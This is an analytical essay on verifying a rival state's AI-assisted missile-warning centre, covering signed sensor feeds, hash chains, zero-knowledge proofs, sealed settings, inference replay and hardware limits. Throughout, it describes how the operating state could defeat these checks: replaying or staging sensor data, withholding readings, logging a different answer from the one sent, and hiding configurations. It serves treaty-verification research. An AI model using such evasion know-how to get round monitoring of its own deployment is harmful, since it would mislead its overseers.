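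State B would therefore benefit from using both. The attested program would log a commitment to each input and answer, and State B would pick a few entries at random and ask State A for proofs. Even if State A had broken the chip and falsified the log, every logged answer would still have to be one that the agreed model gives for the logged input. State A could still invent an input that leads to the answer it wants, because neither the chip nor the proof shows whether the sensor data were real.

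## Proving where inputs came from and that none are missing

To rely on a logged radar track, State B would have to establish four separate things about it.

| Property | What it means for the track | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | A particular radar produced it, and nobody has altered it | A digital signature made inside the radar |
| Freshness | The radar produced it now, not last Tuesday | A random challenge from State B |
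| Completeness | State A has left out nothing that the radar recorded | Sequence numbers and a hash chain, for known radars only |
| Truth | A missile was really there | Independent evidence; no cryptography can supply it |

If State A replays a genuine recording of last year's missile test, the track is authentic but not fresh. If a radar mistakes a flock of birds for an aircraft and State A immediately passes on every reading, the data are authentic, fresh and complete, but not true.

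In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons writes that authentication aims to confirm who sent a message and that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it. These aims roughly cover authenticity and freshness.

### Signing inside the sensor

A digital signature uses two linked keys, one private and one public. A chip inside the radar creates both and signs the radar's readings with the private key, which never leaves the chip. State B records the public key when State A enrols the radar, and uses it to check the signatures. If anyone changes the range in a signed reading from 900 kilometres to 90, the check fails.

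*Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) describes sensors that work this way. Each reading contains metadata such as the time, the location and a cryptographic link to earlier readings. The sensor can also hash sections of a reading separately, so its owner can reveal one section and keep the rest hidden. State A could use this to show when a radar produced a reading without showing what the radar detected.

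A simpler method uses one secret key both to create and to check a code attached to each message. Mukhortova, who compares this method with digital signatures for nuclear-test inspections, notes that signatures can also stop a sender from later denying that it sent the data. With a shared key, either state could have created the code, so State A could dismiss an embarrassing reading as State B's forgery.

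The time in a reading comes from the radar's clock, which State A might be able to reset. State B can narrow down the time without trusting the clock by sending a challenge, as in attestation. If State B sends a challenge at 02:10 and at 02:15 receives the hash of a reading that contains it, the radar must have signed that reading between those times.

However, the chip could have signed an old recording during those five minutes. State A controls what reaches the chip, so it could disconnect the chip from the antenna and connect it to a computer that plays back last year's echoes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes verifying the configuration of military systems such as drones, which raises a similar problem because somebody has to confirm that the trusted chip is really part of the drone. State B would need inspections or seals that show tampering.

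The chip should also sign the measurements before any software filters or calibrates them. If it signs afterwards, State A can change the filter and still get a valid signature. An attested program could filter the signed measurements later, using settings that State B had checked.

### How a hash chain exposes a missing reading

Suppose a radar signs one reading every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour. Like the entries in the query log, each reading contains its own number and the hash of the one before it. State A wants to withhold reading 48, in which the object slows down and starts to look like a balloon. The table shows the hashes around it, shortened to four characters.

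| Reading | Hash of the previous reading | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 77e0 | 9c1e |
| 47 | 9c1e | 3f7a |
| 48 (withheld) | 3f7a | b208 |
| 49 | b208 | 61d5 |

State A withholds reading 48 and hands over the other 99. State B sees that the numbers jump from 47 to 49. Each reading should also contain the hash of the one before it, but reading 47 hashes to 3f7a and reading 49 contains b208, so there must have been another reading in between.

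State A can't renumber reading 49 to close the gap, because the signature covers the number. It can't invent a harmless reading 48 either, because it doesn't have the radar's private key. Even if it stole the key, the invented reading would have a different hash from the b208 in reading 49, so State A would have to re-sign all 52 later readings. State B would notice if it already held the original hash of any of them.

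The links alone don't reveal whether readings are missing from the end of the sequence. If State A withholds readings 96 to 100, the first 95 still link together correctly. State B can detect the gap only because it knows that an hour should produce 100 readings, so the radar has to sign one every 36 seconds even when it has detected nothing.

A complete archive also doesn't prove that the model received everything in it. The attested program that calls the model would have to check the signatures, numbers and links itself. It could then pass on every reading or, if there were too many for the model to use, apply a selection rule that both states had approved.

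### Sensors that never join the chain or drop out

If State A has 12 radars and enrols only 10, the other two never appear in any chain. State B may spot a large radar in satellite photographs, but it has little chance of discovering an informant or a tapped cable.

State A can also switch off an enrolled sensor and report a fault. State B can see that readings are missing but can't tell from the gap whether the fault was real. *ChainGuards* (2026), which describes a system for checking sensor data, lists problems that honest sensors commonly have, including missing data, drift and stuck values, and says that better hardware is often too expensive a fix. An agreement therefore has to tolerate some faults, even though State A might need to switch a sensor off for only one night. The monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty, for example, allows a station that samples the air for radioactive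 particles to be out of action for up to 15 days a year, including seven in a row.

Outage rates can help State B judge whether missing inputs are suspicious. A sensor that is down for 15 days a year is unavailable on about 4% of nights. If two such sensors fail independently, both will be down on roughly one night in 600. State B would therefore have good reason to be suspicious if the two sensors most likely to contradict an alarm both failed on the night of the alarm. But a storm or a cyberattack could also disable both at once, and State B would probably do this calculation only after State A had acted.

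*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar excuse, in which a government claims to have lost AI chips that it has secretly moved. It suggests making chips require an operating licence, which the other states can deny to any missing chip. This works because a missing chip benefits a government only if the government can use it. Revoking the sensor's licence would instead help State A, which would benefit from the sensor's absence.

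State B could ask for a rule barring the centre from recommending a launch while certain sensors are down. State A would be right to refuse, since an enemy could then block a recommendation by jamming one of those sensors before a real attack. A more realistic rule would require the attested program to list every missing sensor in the model's input. The model might still fail to use the list, but its input would show whether the data were complete.

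### Simmons's scheme for nuclear-test monitoring

Cold War researchers, including Simmons at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had to solve part of this problem for a treaty banning nuclear tests. The monitoring state would put seismic stations in the territory of another state, the host, which would carry the stations' messages out. The monitoring state worried that the host would alter the data, and the host worried that the stations would send out more than seismic data.

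Ordinary encryption would add to the host's worry by hiding the messages from it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a scheme that serves both states. The station encrypts each message with a secret key. The host gets a different key, which can decrypt messages but not create them, so it can read each message before forwarding it and confirm that it contains only what the two states agreed.

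The station adds a fixed pattern to each message so that the monitor can recognise forgeries. In one of Simmons's examples, each message is 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. The host can make up an encrypted message, but it can't control what the message decrypts to, so the result will end in 16 zeros only about once in 65,536 tries.

Simmons then found a way for the monitor to cheat. Some signature methods use a new random number for each message, and the station can replace that number with a hidden message. A receiver who knows the secret signing key can recover the hidden message by solving an equation, while the host sees a valid signature on the agreed data. In the methods Simmons examined, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

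*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many US Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos, without revealing which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have insisted on signatures that the United States couldn't forge. But ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, since they have 1,024 combinations, so a signature that could carry ten hidden bits could have ruined the plan.

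A later Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, describes how to link two or more authentication channels so that each state has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the parties cooperate, and a neutral third party can also check the data. State A's radars could likewise contain one signing chip from each state. State A would then worry, as the host did, that State B's signatures could contain hidden messages. Some signature methods prevent this by allowing only one valid signature per message, but the best-known ones aren't post-quantum.

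Test-ban monitoring now uses signatures. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, also from Sandia, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, reports that software that supports public-key authentication is in use at more than 100 sites. The software works with keys held in separate hardware.

State B has a harder problem than the one Simmons solved. A test-ban treaty can name every station, but a warning centre may use satellites, radars, aircraft and intercepted messages, some of which State A won't admit to having. Seismologists also know what they are looking for, so the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment could ask how small an underground explosion a network would detect with high confidence, even if someone tried to evade or spoof it. Nobody could give a comparable figure for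 a model's reading of unusual radio traffic.

The biggest difference between the Sandia scheme and State A's case is the need for secrecy. The scheme hides no data from any participant at any time, which is acceptable for ground vibrations. If State A shared its readings this way, its main rival would learn what State A's radars can and can't detect.

### Valid signatures on misleading pictures

The Sandia scheme also assumes that the instruments work and that all cheating involves altering the data afterwards. Recent experience with cameras shows what can go wrong when that assumption fails.

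C2PA is a technical standard for recording where an image came from and how people have edited it. A compatible camera signs each photograph, and anyone can check the signature with free software. Nikon (2025) announced this feature for its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025, as part of a service that "increases the credibility of images".

Nikon confirmed a flaw eight days later. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode let it sign an image from a camera that had no signing feature. He later got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane by encoding the picture in Nikon's own file format, inserting it into a file from a second camera, and using the multiple-exposure mode. The result was an exact digital copy of the AI image with a valid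 signature.

The camera signed data that hadn't come from its own image sensor, because one of its functions accepted data from elsewhere. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. A radar could have the same weakness if it has a training mode that adds simulated targets, so State B should check that the chip never signs simulated data as real.

Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued for the camera, so honest photographers also lost their proof. If someone discovered a similar flaw in State A's radars during a crisis, State B would have to distrust all readings from that type of radar, including the genuine ones.

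Withdrawing the certificates didn't fully solve the problem either. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's service. According to PetaPixel, the checking tools could look for withdrawn certificates but didn't by default, so Horshack's images still passed. heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon switched off its online verification for all its cameras, while other checking sites continued to accept the false images. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

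A software update could presumably fix Nikon's flaw, but no update can stop a sensor from recording a staged scene. Suppose State A anchors a barge near State B's test range and burns a rocket motor on it. State A's infrared satellite records a hot plume, signs the reading at once and adds it to an unbroken chain. The reading is accurate and passes every cryptographic check, but it leads the model to flag a possible missile launch by State B.

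### Committing to a document store

Signatures are less useful for documents than for radar readings, because State A's own agencies write most of what its centre retrieves. A signature can prove which agency wrote a report, but not that the report is accurate. State B might still want proof that State A didn't rearrange its archive to suit the crisis.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, can provide part of that proof. State A hashes every passage in the store, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. With four passages whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

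H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

State A publishes the root before any crisis. To prove later that passage 3 was in the store, it hands over the passage, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). State B computes h₃ from the passage, combines it with the other two hashes and compares the result with the root. For a store of about a million passages, the proof needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

State B could use this to check that its notice of a planned test is in the store. Because it wrote the notice, it knows the exact text and can ask State A for the proof without learning anything about the other documents. It can't do the same for a reassuring intelligence report it has never heard of.

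Even if the notice is in the store, the search may not find it. State A could also choose five alarming passages by hand, and all of them would pass the membership check. To rule out hand-picking, State A has to prove that it ran the agreed search.

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that can provide such a proof on request. The operator commits to each version of its document store. If a user disputes a result, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof that the published search procedure, applied to that version, returns exactly the passages the user received. The proof takes milliseconds to check and keeps the rest of the store secret. State A would need to produce proofs only for the searches that State B disputed, and could do so after the crisis.

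To keep the proof manageable, V3DB sorts the passages into clusters and searches only those closest to the query, so it can miss a good match in another cluster. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) proves a more accurate type of search, which most large systems use. This search links each passage to similar ones and follows the links towards the query. A proof took 0.8 seconds for a collection of one million items and 2.0 seconds for 100 million, so proving time is unlikely to be an obstacle for a centre that runs a few searches a day.

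Both systems leave State A ways to cheat. Atlas proves that the search followed the links correctly, but not that State A built the links properly. If no link leads to the notice of the test, the search won't find it, even though the notice is in the store and both proofs are valid. State B could prevent this by requiring an attested program to build the links.

V3DB doesn't determine which version of the store is current. State A could keep using last month's version, which doesn't contain the notice, and still produce valid proofs of its searches. State B would need a numbered public list of roots and a rule that each search must use the latest root. As Qiu and colleagues point out, V3DB also can't force an operator to answer or to produce a proof. The proof starts from a query that State A has already turned into numbers, so the agreement would have to specify how the centre's software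 turns sensor data into a query.

### Comparing State A's record with State B's own

States already use independent measurements to check arms treaties. Fujimoto and Benz mention photographic satellites and electronic surveillance, which produce results that trained experts can validate against objective standards. State B could compare State A's signed readings with what its own satellites recorded.

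Unlike most verifiers, State B could also check many of the readings against what it already knows, because they concern its own forces. If State A's log contains a launch from State B's territory at 02:14, State B knows whether it launched anything. An ally or a neutral state would be harder to convince, because State B would deny the launch whether or not it happened.

This kind of comparison is better at exposing fabrication than omission. Suppose State B can independently check 30% of the events in the log. It then has a 30% chance of catching a single fabricated event, and about an 83% chance of catching at least one of five. These odds assume that State A doesn't know which events State B can check, but State A can calculate when many of State B's satellites will pass overhead and time a fabrication to avoid them.

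If the log contains no image of State B's parked bombers, State B can't tell whether State A left the image out or never took one. It also can't use a satellite to check an informant's report or an intercepted message. And to challenge a reading in public, State B might have to reveal what its own satellites can see.

Treaties that rely on satellites and similar national systems forbid states to interfere with those systems or deliberately conceal evidence, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. But states may still block the collection of military intelligence unrelated to the treaty. Treaty evidence and other intelligence would be very hard to separate for a warning radar, because its readings would be both.

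### What signed feeds would reveal

According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union during the Cold War saw attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as little different from espionage. State A could fairly make the same objection, since a promise about which model it runs doesn't reduce anyone's weapons.

A full feed would reveal where each radar is, how often it scans and how small an object it can detect. State B could also map the gaps in State A's coverage by launching small research rockets on progressively lower trajectories and checking whether each one appears in the readings.

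State A could send only hashes during normal operation and reveal selected readings after a dispute. Each reading would need to include a secret random number, as in any commitment. The radar would also have to send the same amount of data on the same schedule whether or not it had detected anything. Otherwise, a burst of hashes just after a launch would show that the radar had detected it.

Even then, State B would learn when each radar was out of action, because it can detect missing readings only if it knows when to expect them. A state planning an attack would know from a missing hash at 03:00 that the radar had stopped working. State A could hide this by delivering the hashes a week late, but the delay would let it rewrite the chain after a crisis.

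## Verifying settings that are secret or must change

State B can only test settings it knows about, and its results hold only until State A changes those settings. It therefore wants State A to publish and freeze its thresholds, prompts and rules of engagement. State A has good reasons to refuse, because an enemy who knows a threshold can plan around it, and a threshold that made sense before a cyberattack may be dangerous after it.

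Cryptography helps more with settings that are secret than with settings that must change. State A can prove facts about a number without revealing it, but no proof can show State B how the centre will behave under settings that nobody has tried.

Suppose the centre raises State A's alert level when a warning scores 90% or more. At 02:00 a cyberattack disables half of State A's radars. Real launches now get lower scores because fewer sensors confirm them, so State A wants to lower the threshold to 70% within five minutes. To State B, this looks the same as making the system harsher. The table shows how four possible arrangements would work in this case.

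| Arrangement | What State B can establish | What State A gives away | Can State A switch to 70% by 02:05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | The centre runs exactly the settings State B tested | Every setting | Only by breaking the agreement |
| List of approved configurations | The centre runs one of the configurations State B tested | Everything on the list, and possibly which configuration is in use | Yes, if one on the list uses 70% |
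| Permitted range | A secret threshold lies between two agreed limits | The limits | Yes, if 70% is within them |
| Sealed commitment, opened later | State A fixed a value by a certain time and, after the delay, what the value was | Nothing at first, then its past settings | Yes |

### Fixed configurations and approved lists

A fixed configuration gives State B the strongest evidence but leaves State A with two bad options during the cyberattack. State A can keep a threshold that no longer suits its sensors, or break the agreement when State B is most likely to see a breach as preparation for war.

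*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a strict version called a binding commitment, in which the owner locks its AI chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and can't unlock them early. If State A used 30-day locks and normally renewed each one with ten days left, a missed renewal would give State B ten days' warning before the lock expired. This could suit a rule that State A never expects to break, such as requiring an officer's approval for every launch, but no state is likely to accept it for an alarm threshold.

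A list of approved configurations works better if the two states can foresee the emergency. It might include one configuration for peacetime, one for high tension and one for damaged radars. State B could test a list of 20 configurations thoroughly. Testing each one 20 times on each of 10,000 invented warnings would take 4 million runs, or about 46 days on one machine at one second per run.

The agreement could also limit the order in which configurations are used. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system, which Perry designed with Daniil Zhukov, that uses such rules to track warheads. Every location, status and operation must come from an agreed list, and only certain operations may follow others. State A might similarly have to use the high-tension configuration before a harsher one, although a surprise attack could force it to skip that step.

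Approvals may be hard to withdraw. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers letting states sign some uses of a chip as permanently allowed, but warns that a model's dangers may emerge only long after its release. If State B discovered that the damaged-radar configuration makes the model recommend launches on weak evidence, State A might already depend on that configuration.

### Proving that a secret threshold is within a range

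State A could publish a commitment to its threshold v and prove in zero knowledge that v lies between, say, 65% and 96%. That range contains 32 whole numbers, so v − 65 fits into five binary digits:

v − 65 = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄

State A proves, without revealing the digits, that the equation holds and that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. If v is 90, the difference is 25, or 11001 in binary. If v is 60, the difference is −5, which no five binary digits can produce, so State A can't make a valid proof.

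After four minutes of preparation, Perry and Zhukov's proofs took about 33 minutes to make and 23 milliseconds to check. That would be too slow for the cyberattack, but each proof covers a whole warhead record and about 23 million arithmetic conditions. With a standard hash function, proving that a single value belongs to a hash tree takes about 826,000 conditions. At the same speed, a proof about one threshold might take a little over a minute. State A could also prepare proofs for all 32 values in advance. If State B trusts the attestation hardware, it doesn't need a proof, because the attested program can reject any value outside the range.

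Choosing the range is harder than proving that a value is inside it. If the range includes 70% for emergencies, State A can also use 70% on an ordinary day without State B knowing. If the range starts at 85%, State A cannot use 70% during the cyberattack, the same problem it would have with a fixed configuration.

A new commitment also reveals that State A has changed something. As with the radar hashes, State A could hide this by publishing on a fixed schedule.

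### Opening sealed settings after a delay

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes sealed declarations for nuclear talks with North Korea. A full list of nuclear sites could become a target list if the talks collapsed, so North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start but reveal it one site at a time.

Their design covers North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, each with its own sealed entry, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. The other entries record that there is no site. If the United States became suspicious of a particular place, North Korea could open the entry for that place and keep the rest sealed. It couldn't later add a site it had left out.

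State A could seal an entry for every setting every minute, including settings it has switched off, so that it couldn't later deny having used one. The attested program should create these entries itself, since otherwise State A could seal a threshold of 90% while running at 70%. Perry and Zhukov's system took 157 milliseconds to commit to a record, so State A could change its threshold and seal the new value almost immediately. Months later, State B would choose which entries to open.

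This arrangement gives State A the most freedom, but State B learns nothing on the night of the cyberattack. The arrangement deters State A only if State A's leaders care about what State B will discover later. State A could also refuse to open an entry. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can, but this may matter little after a war has started.

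Opening an entry can reveal more than the value in it. In the warhead system, opening one record can reveal where the warhead was when the previous record was made, because under the rules, only a transport operation can change its location. Similarly, if State A could change its threshold by at most five percentage points at a time under the agreement, an opened value of 90% would show that the previous value was between 85% and 95%.

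The seal may also have to last for years, and confidence in a hash function can fall over that time. Perry and Zhukov apply an American and a Russian hash function to the same data and store both results. A state would have to defeat both functions to substitute a different value later.

### Emergency exceptions

Perry and Zhukov also allow a state to break a rule openly. In their example, Russia moves a warhead by rail on a journey that must take 72 to 80 hours, and a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia can't prove that it followed the rule, so it marks the record as an exception, gives the reason and proves that it has done both. The United States can accept the explanation or refer the case to a joint commission.

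State A could use the same procedure to lower its threshold to 70% when the permitted range starts at 85%. But disclosing the reason would reveal to a rival that half of State A's radars were down. State A would do better to seal the reason and open it a month later. State B would then know immediately that State A had left the agreed range but wouldn't know why until the reason was opened, which could itself be alarming.

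Exceptions are also easy to abuse. A state planning an attack needs only one, so it could still abuse them even if the two states allowed only three a year and made each one expire after 24 hours.

### Why a permitted range is hard to test

State B has to know that every combination of permitted settings is acceptable, because State A can choose any of them. Suppose the agreement permits ten values for each of eight settings: four thresholds, the prompt's wording, the retrieval rule, the temperature and the method of combining repeated answers. Together they allow 100 million combinations. At one second per test, a single machine would need more than three years to test them all on one warning. A thousand machines would need 28 hours, but State B would want to test thousands of warnings.

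State B can skip most combinations if it knows which direction of a setting makes the centre harsher. Lowering an alarm threshold never makes the centre less harsh, so State B needs to test only the lowest permitted value of each threshold. That leaves 10,000 combinations of the other four settings, which have no consistently harsher direction. For example, a higher temperature can make a strike recommendation more likely with one prompt and less likely with another. Two settings that are each safe alone can also be dangerous in combination, as the loss of the F-18 showed.

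Random testing can take far fewer tests than trying every combination, but it can miss rare violations. If 1% of the combinations broke the agreement, 300 random tests would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all of them. So if 300 tests find no violation, State B can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. But with 100 million combinations, that could still leave up to about a million bad ones, and State A can pick one on purpose, just as it could with a dangerous instruction. If only one combination were bad, State B would need about 300 million random tests for a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many as testing every combination once.

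State B should therefore search as an attacker would, starting with the harshest combinations it has found and changing one setting at a time. It can then ask State A to remove any bad combination from the agreement. But State A benefits if State B misses even one, which favours a short list of approved configurations over a wide range.

### Fixed templates and open text

The calculation above assumes that State A chooses among ten wordings of the prompt. If State A can write whatever it likes, using a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about 10^481 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but if even one in 10^400 made sense, there would be about as many sensible prompts as atoms in the observable universe.

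A fixed template limits the possible messages to a number that State B can test. For example, the centre's software might fill in the blanks in "[Sensor] detected [event] near [region] at [time of day]; [number] other sensors agree". With ten options for each of the five blanks, there are 100,000 possible messages. The two states would have to fix the layout as well as the words. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends hashing prompt templates when recording a model's results, because even a formatting change can alter the model's behaviour.

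But a single blank for an analyst's comments would again allow open text, and so would retrieved documents, which may be longer than the rest of the prompt. To keep the number of possible inputs small, software would have to reduce each document to a few fixed categories, losing details that might show a warning to be false. A template also can't describe a threat its designers didn't foresee.

State A could instead use two input routes. Only warnings entered through a template could lead to a launch recommendation. Officers could also ask questions in open text, but the advice they received would not trigger any action. State B could test the template route thoroughly. The open-text advice might still influence the officers, so the agreement would limit the software's actions more firmly than State A's decisions.

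### Records that State B can replay

If State A keeps the right to change its settings, State B needs a record of the ones behind each recommendation. Proposals for such records have become quite specific. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists what a verifier needs to reproduce a model's calculations exactly on Nvidia chips:

- the type of chip
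- the exact weights, including any rounding
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together at each step

The list leaves out sampling settings such as temperature, so State A would have to record those and the random seed. With this information, the chips don't have to run more slowly to make their rounding predictable. State A would have to avoid a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order, because the method fails with them. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so State B might not need the same hardware.

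The rounding can expose some hidden queries. If State A ran 20 copies of a warning together but recorded a batch of one, the rounding errors in the model's internal numbers would usually differ from those in State B's replay. State B could check this only if State A had logged a hash of the internal numbers from its own run. State A could still hide the extra queries by running them one after another or on another machine.

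Storage is not an obstacle. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes random audits of commercial AI services, estimates that the provider must keep about one kilobyte per token. At that rate, three 200-token recommendations a day would require about 220 megabytes a year.

Random audits suit companies that answer millions of questions. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. State A's centre, at three warnings a day, would take almost three years to produce 3,200 records, and State A might need to falsify only one. State B should therefore replay every record that State A agrees to open.

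Replay also can't reveal a recommendation that State A never logged. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a tamper-evident ledger to catch attempts to smuggle a model out of a data centre, and assumes that the ledger records every message correctly. Without that guarantee, an attacker could log the answer the model should have given and send a different one. In the same way, State A could log the recommendation the model should have given and send its own officers a different one.

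### Limits built into the hardware

Hardware could go further than a record and stop a forbidden configuration from running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can block any operation that breaks the rules. Several states could share control of the rules, so that a change would need signatures from all or most of them.

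Shared control would give State B a veto during the cyberattack. Some versions of the design also stop the chip if it misses an update due at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. If State B stopped signing updates during a war, State A's warning centre could shut down. The proposal partly addresses this with a permanent set of basic rules that the chip falls back on when other rules expire. The peacetime configuration could serve as these permanent rules, but a mistake in them would be very hard to correct.

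The AI chip also can't monitor what happens to its output. If an ordinary computer compares the model's score with the alarm threshold, the chip can't enforce that threshold. The agreement would have to require that the comparison run on the protected hardware or that the alarm accept only instructions signed by that hardware.

Baker and colleagues suggest expressing many deployment rules as checks on a model's inputs and outputs. This could suit State A better than fixed settings. If a rule blocks certain recommendations, State A can still change the prompt and the thresholds behind them, as long as the agreed check runs.

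The people who proposed these methods don't consider them ready. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls the verification of military configurations more speculative than its other uses, and says it would be very difficult to stop a state from swapping the chip during a conflict. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of the hardware could take less than two years to design and test, but that most verification methods needed years of research. They suggested that physical inspection could often fill the gap, but it is hard to imagine a state allowing that inside a missile-warning centre. In September 2026, Ansari estimated that attested inference was two to three years from use as a governance tool, and that hardware certificates for each output were five to ten years away. Ansari's similar estimate for zero-knowledge proofs soon looked too long, so these estimates may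 also be too pessimistic.

### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

Like attestation, a limit that State A can evade still makes cheating harder and increases the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Unlike most of the hardware, these programmes need no new technology.

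Keeping two sets of records is also risky for the cheater. Perry and Zhukov argue that nuclear states keep their warhead databases accurate because a false second database could make them lose track of a weapon. Similarly, an officer in the warning centre could act on the declared configuration while a colleague was using the secret one. But this argument is weaker for the centre than for warheads, because State A might need the secret configuration for only one night.

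State B could read too much into a successful check. Suppose it initially sees a 20% chance that State A is cheating, and an honest State A always passes. If a cheating State A would pass half the time, a pass should reduce State B's estimate to 11%. If it would pass nine times out of ten, the estimate should fall only to 18%. But an official who hears that the centre "passed verification" may think the risk is close to zero.

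A verification system can look convincing long before it can resist a hostile state. Ansari found none of the 20 methods in the review adequate against such a state, although 15 already had a commercial basis. State B could receive tidy logs and valid signatures every day from a system that State A knows how to evade.

The harm from this depends on how State B uses the result. If State B keeps its own satellites and forces as they were, a weak check does it little harm and may still catch a careless violation. If it takes bombers off alert because State A passed the check, it could end up less safe than it was without an agreement.
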